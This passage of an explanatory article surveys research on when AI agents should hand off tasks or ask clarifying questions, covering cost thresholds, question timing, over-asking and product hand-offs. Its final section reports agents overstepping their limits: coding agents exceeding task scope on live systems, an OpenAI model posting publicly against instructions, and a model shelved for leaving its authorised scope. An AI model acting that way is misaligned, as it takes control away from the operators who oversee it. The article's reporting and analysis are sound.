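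A model's size doesn't predict its threshold. The larger Qwen model's threshold is 25 percentage points higher than the smaller one's, but GPT-5-mini's is 38 points lower than the smaller GPT-5-nano's. An operator who switches to a larger model in the same family may therefore change how often the agent hands off tasks, even if the prompt stays the same.

A model's confidence also doesn't predict its threshold. Some of the overconfident models were very cautious. Mixtral 8x7B estimated its own accuracy at 97%, when the models' actual averages were between 75% and 80%, but it had one of the two highest thresholds.

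In a fifth set of cases, about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident, the six models tested handed off between 68% and 98% of the time. The stated accuracy made little difference in these cases.

### Stating the costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as a hand-off, which makes 75% the best threshold. They also varied how much the models reasoned before answering. The table shows how often each model made the choice this threshold requires.

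| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone didn't help Qwen3.5-9B because, although its predictions improved, it handed off less often. With both changes, GPT-5-mini still made the wrong choice about one time in eight.

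Training worked better. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on written examples of how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error, and compare the result with the cost of a hand-off. The trained model chose correctly in at least 98.3% of cases on every dataset and with every wording of the costs. This included the film ratings, which it hadn't seen in training.

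When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, the trained model's score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but with an accuracy it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%. If an error counts as much as 50 hand-offs, any figure in that range leads to a hand-off, so making one up does no harm. If an error counts as much as four hand-offs, the same figures lead the model to act, even though it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught the model to apply the threshold rule to a probability it was given, which is easy, but an agent working with an unfamiliar database has to estimate that probability itself.

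The recipient of a handed-off task is always right in these tests, because the recorded human decision counts as the truth. Every choice was between two answers, and the costs were fixed. The experiment included no Claude or Gemini models, and none of the strongest models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Because thresholds varied so much even within a model family, the results are weak evidence of how those models would behave.

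The second turn also reminded the model that it could hand off. In real use, an agent usually gets no such reminder and has to notice for itself that something is missing.

### Asking too rarely

Researchers test how agents handle uncertainty by leaving something out of an instruction. In *InteractWeb-Bench* (2026), agents built websites for simulated users. The agents understood the general intent well but rarely identified missing or ambiguous requirements. They mostly treated the instructions as complete and started building.

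An agent that guesses what an unclear request means can fail a task it could otherwise do. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post, reports that in ClarEval, a test by Li, Wu and Chang, models solved 89% of programming problems with full descriptions but only 9% after the researchers removed a goal or a premise, or made a term ambiguous. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, since a program that follows a different but reasonable reading would presumably fail the same tests. The models' results when they could ask questions correlated only weakly (0.32) with their results when they couldn't, so an operator can't assume that a model that programs well is also good at asking questions.

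One remedy is to give the job of noticing gaps to a separate agent. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, used software repair tasks with details removed from the instructions. One agent edited the code, while another read the history of its work and looked for missing information. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the results were:

| Set-up | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Incomplete instructions, no questions allowed | 54.8% |
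| Incomplete instructions, one agent that can ask | 61.2% |
| Incomplete instructions, separate agent looks for gaps | 69.4% |
| Complete instructions | 70.4% |

The first and last rows come from the blog post, which describes the June 2026 revision of the paper. The post also reports that the pair of agents asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks. On the rest, the pair solved 76.9%, almost the same as the 77.6% solved by the agent that couldn't ask. These figures imply that on the tasks where the pair did ask, it solved about 66%, compared with about 44% for the agent that couldn't ask, so the pair mostly asked where asking helped.

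The pair built on another model, Kimi K2.6, also solved 69.4% of the tasks but asked more than three times as many questions. The person answering would notice the difference even though the success rate alone wouldn't show it.

### Asking too late

Even a good question is less useful if the agent has already done much of the work. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, using 84 incomplete tasks and four models. They didn't let the agents ask questions, but supplied the missing fact at set points in a task. The experiment therefore measures how much an answer helps at each point, separately from whether the agent would have asked for it.

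The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. An agent with a missing goal doesn't know exactly what to produce, and one with a missing input doesn't know which data to use. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks that use software tools, while SWE-Bench Pro consists of code repairs that can take over a hundred actions. The percentages are shares of the task's usual length.

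| Missing fact | Known from the start | Supplied at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

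On MCP-Atlas, knowing the goal from the start added 0.40 to the chance of success, and three-quarters of that gain was gone by the 30% mark. Gulati and colleagues explain the loss by how much of the agent's work depends on the missing fact. In their model, the value of an answer is at most

value at the start × (1 − share of the work so far that depends on the fact).

Suppose knowing at the start which new database system the company wants would be worth 40 to the migration agent. If 75% of the scripts the agent has now written work with only one system, finding out now is worth at most 10. In the model, the agent can't redo any of that work.

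Gulati and colleagues found that in code repair, a goal supplied at the 90% mark still raised the chance of success from 0.46 to 0.71, perhaps because code is easy to rewrite. This contradicts the claim in their summary that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. An agent that notices late that information is missing should therefore often still ask for it. Each row of the table is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so differences of a few hundredths aren't meaningful.

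In Shaikh's simulation, by contrast, a small model did better when it waited before handing off, because each new token gave evidence about whether the answer would succeed. An agent that builds the wrong report learns little from its own work about which report the user wanted, so waiting doesn't help it.

In a further 300 sessions on simulated office tasks, Gulati and colleagues let three models ask whenever they chose:

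| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | Not compared |

The paper classifies GPT-5.2 as asking too often. But every task lacked some information, although the agent could sometimes succeed without it, so an asking rate of 52% doesn't show that GPT-5.2 asked too much. The paper also suggests that Claude did better because its questions were better, yet it describes GPT-5.2's questions as more specific. Even agents with complete instructions rarely succeeded, so success is a poor measure of the questions here. The timing of the questions is clearer evidence, because both models that asked usually did so long after an answer about the goal would have been most useful.

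A separate agent that looks for gaps may also help with timing. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*, Edwards and Schuster's pair of agents asked 42% of its questions early in the task and 43% in the middle, while their single agent asked 44% of its questions late.

### Asking too often

To find out whether an agent asks too many questions, researchers have to include some requests with nothing missing. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025) did this in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, using tasks such as booking travel, editing documents and controlling a car. An agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, asked 2.68 questions per task when the request was ambiguous and still asked 2.15 when nothing was missing.

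Suri and colleagues' alternative, SAGE-Agent, looks for uncertainty in the commands it could run. If a user wants to call "Alex from work" and only one Alex in the contacts has a work number, only one command fits and the agent doesn't need to ask. If the user wants to text Maya, who has a home number and a work number, two commands fit, each with a 0.5 probability of being right. Asking which number to use would raise the agent's chance of choosing the right command from 0.5 to 1, so the question is worth 0.5. The agent subtracts a penalty for each time it has already asked about the same detail, and stops asking when the best remaining question is worth too little.

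| Agent, with GPT-4o | Correct commands, ambiguous requests | Questions | Correct commands, complete requests | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can ask questions | 42.9% | 2.68 | 61.2% | 2.15 |
| Also sees what each command requires | 55.7% | 2.56 | 68.1% | 2.10 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 | 71.7% | 1.08 |

On ambiguous requests, about three-quarters of the gain in accuracy came from showing the agent what each command requires. The rest came from the rule for choosing questions, which also nearly halved the number of questions. But the rule values a question only by the chance of running the right command, so an agent using it would ask about which song to play as readily as about which database to delete.

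Suri and colleagues also used this measure of certainty to train small Qwen models to choose between asking, running a command, declining and answering directly. A correct command earned more reward when its certainty was higher, and a question earned more when the best command's certainty was lower. At a certainty of 0.9, for example, a correct command kept 90% of its reward and a question kept 10%. A 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 36.5% to 65.2%, compared with 55.0% under the same training without this weighting. These are the best of three training runs.

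### Working out what an answer is worth

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) take the stakes into account. Their agent values a question as the migration agent valued its test run, but a language model supplies all the probabilities, including how likely the user is to want each thing. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value. It then asks the question with the highest remaining value, or acts if no question is worth more than its penalty.

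In one test, the agent received a reward of 1 for correctly guessing an animal or 10 for correctly diagnosing a patient. If asking a question would raise the agent's chance of being right by 5 percentage points, it would add 0.05 to the expected reward for the animal and 0.5 for the patient. If each question subtracts 0.1 from the reward, the agent should ask only about the patient.

Dong and colleagues compared this method with several simpler ones, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until confidence reaches a set level. They tried nine settings of these rules at each cost and kept the best. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, the average rewards after subtracting the cost of the questions were:

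| Cost per question | Value of information | Best simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

Without any tuning, the method did best when the penalty for asking a question was small. At a penalty of 0.20, it did worse than never asking. It had asked only questions that it expected to be worth the penalty, so it probably overestimated what it would learn. The cause is more likely to be the models' probabilities than the method's looking only one question ahead, which by itself would make it ask too little. Dong and colleagues found that the models were less well calibrated on diagnoses than on animals. Across all their tests, they report that the method matched or beat the best simpler rule in 18 of 20 conditions.

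A designer can also describe in words how valuable a person's time is. *LHAW* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the person it could ask. The model completed 64.9% of the intermediate steps that the test checked when it could ask a supervisor, and 56% when it could ask an executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Its gain per question was about 1.4 times as high with the executive, evidently because it dropped some of its less useful questions. Whether dropping them justified the 8.9-percentage-point drop in completed steps depends on the value of the executive's time, which the prompt didn't state as a number.

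### Hand-offs in products

Companies that sell agents also have to decide who takes over when an agent can't finish a task. *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* (Shivam, September 2026) describes a Meta test that Reuters found in internal company posts. Meta's agent Muse phones businesses to book appointments, check stock and get quotes, and the test let it pass calls it couldn't complete to a human contractor. Meta switched this on for half of its employees.

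Some of these hand-offs helped because the contractor was human, not because Muse was unsure what to do. An insurance company kept hanging up when it recognised that an AI was calling, and more evidence or better calibration wouldn't have changed that. A Meta vice-president reported that human callers succeeded 95% to 98% of the time, and the AI alone less often. If a hand-off is a fifth as bad as a failed call and the human succeeds 96% of the time, the agent should hand off any call on which its own chance of success is below 76%.

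Handing a call to a contractor has drawbacks besides the contractor's wages. Employees warned that contractors might see sensitive information, and one reported that a contractor had made a racist reference during a call. A Meta spokesman told Reuters that employees' feedback had been overwhelmingly positive and that the company would add privacy and safety protections before any public release. These risks depend on the call, so an agent should be slower to hand off a question about medical bills than one about a restaurant's opening hours.

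Google had used human operators in a similar way for Duplex, its system for phoning restaurants and other businesses. Duplex signalled an operator when it detected that it couldn't complete a call. For each new kind of task, experienced operators supervised Duplex live until it performed well enough. In 2019 about a quarter of its calls began with a human, and people had to step in on 15% of the rest, so people took part in about 36% of all calls.

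Other companies had their agents hand tasks to different people or disclosed less about handoffs. OpenAI's Operator, which used a web browser to fill in forms and order groceries, could hand control back to the user. Perplexity said that people gave its shopping agent "occasional support" but did not say how often. When the news site TechCrunch used that agent to buy toothpaste, one order failed after three hours because the product was out of stock, and another took eight hours.

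None of these figures measures how carefully people check an agent's plan when it asks for approval, which matters for any product that relies on confirmation before risky actions. In the deletion example, acting without approval was worth 2 on average and deferring to a perfect manager was worth 6. If the manager reads only a share r of the requests and approves the rest unread, deferring is worth 2 + 4r, before counting her time. If she reads half, it is worth 4. If she reads none, it is worth no more than acting alone, although the record will still show that a person approved every deletion.

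### Going beyond an instruction

In the experiments on clarification, the agent lacks a fact that it could get by asking. Suppose the manager asks the migration agent to archive the old customer table, and two tables fit that description. The agent might archive the wrong one because it didn't notice the ambiguity. An agent can also go beyond an instruction it understands, for example by deleting backups to free up space after the manager has told it to leave them alone.

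*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) separates acting on the wrong target from doing more than the task allows. It tested five configurations of the coding agents OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex on 69 groups of tasks in running and updating software, all based on real incidents. Within each group, the right action stayed the same, but the tasks varied in how clearly the instructions stated the intent and the target, and in how much damage a mistake could do.

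Agents acted on the wrong target mostly because the target was unclear. Actions that went too far mostly involved the controls of running systems. Hints about how much damage a mistake could do had only a weak effect, although under the cost threshold they should matter a great deal.

An agent that does too much under a vague instruction may have misjudged what it was allowed to do. Two cases from 2026 look different. In July, OpenAI described a model for long-running tasks that had posted publicly against its instructions. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

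If an instruction rules out public posts, the agent doesn't need to ask whether the user wants one, so a better rule for asking questions would probably not stop it from posting anyway. Better calibration probably wouldn't either, since the agent may be right that posting would help it finish the task. The operator can prevent the post by withholding the password to public accounts. Restricting access doesn't help when the agent is allowed to edit two tables and could choose the wrong one. In that case, it has to notice the ambiguity and ask.
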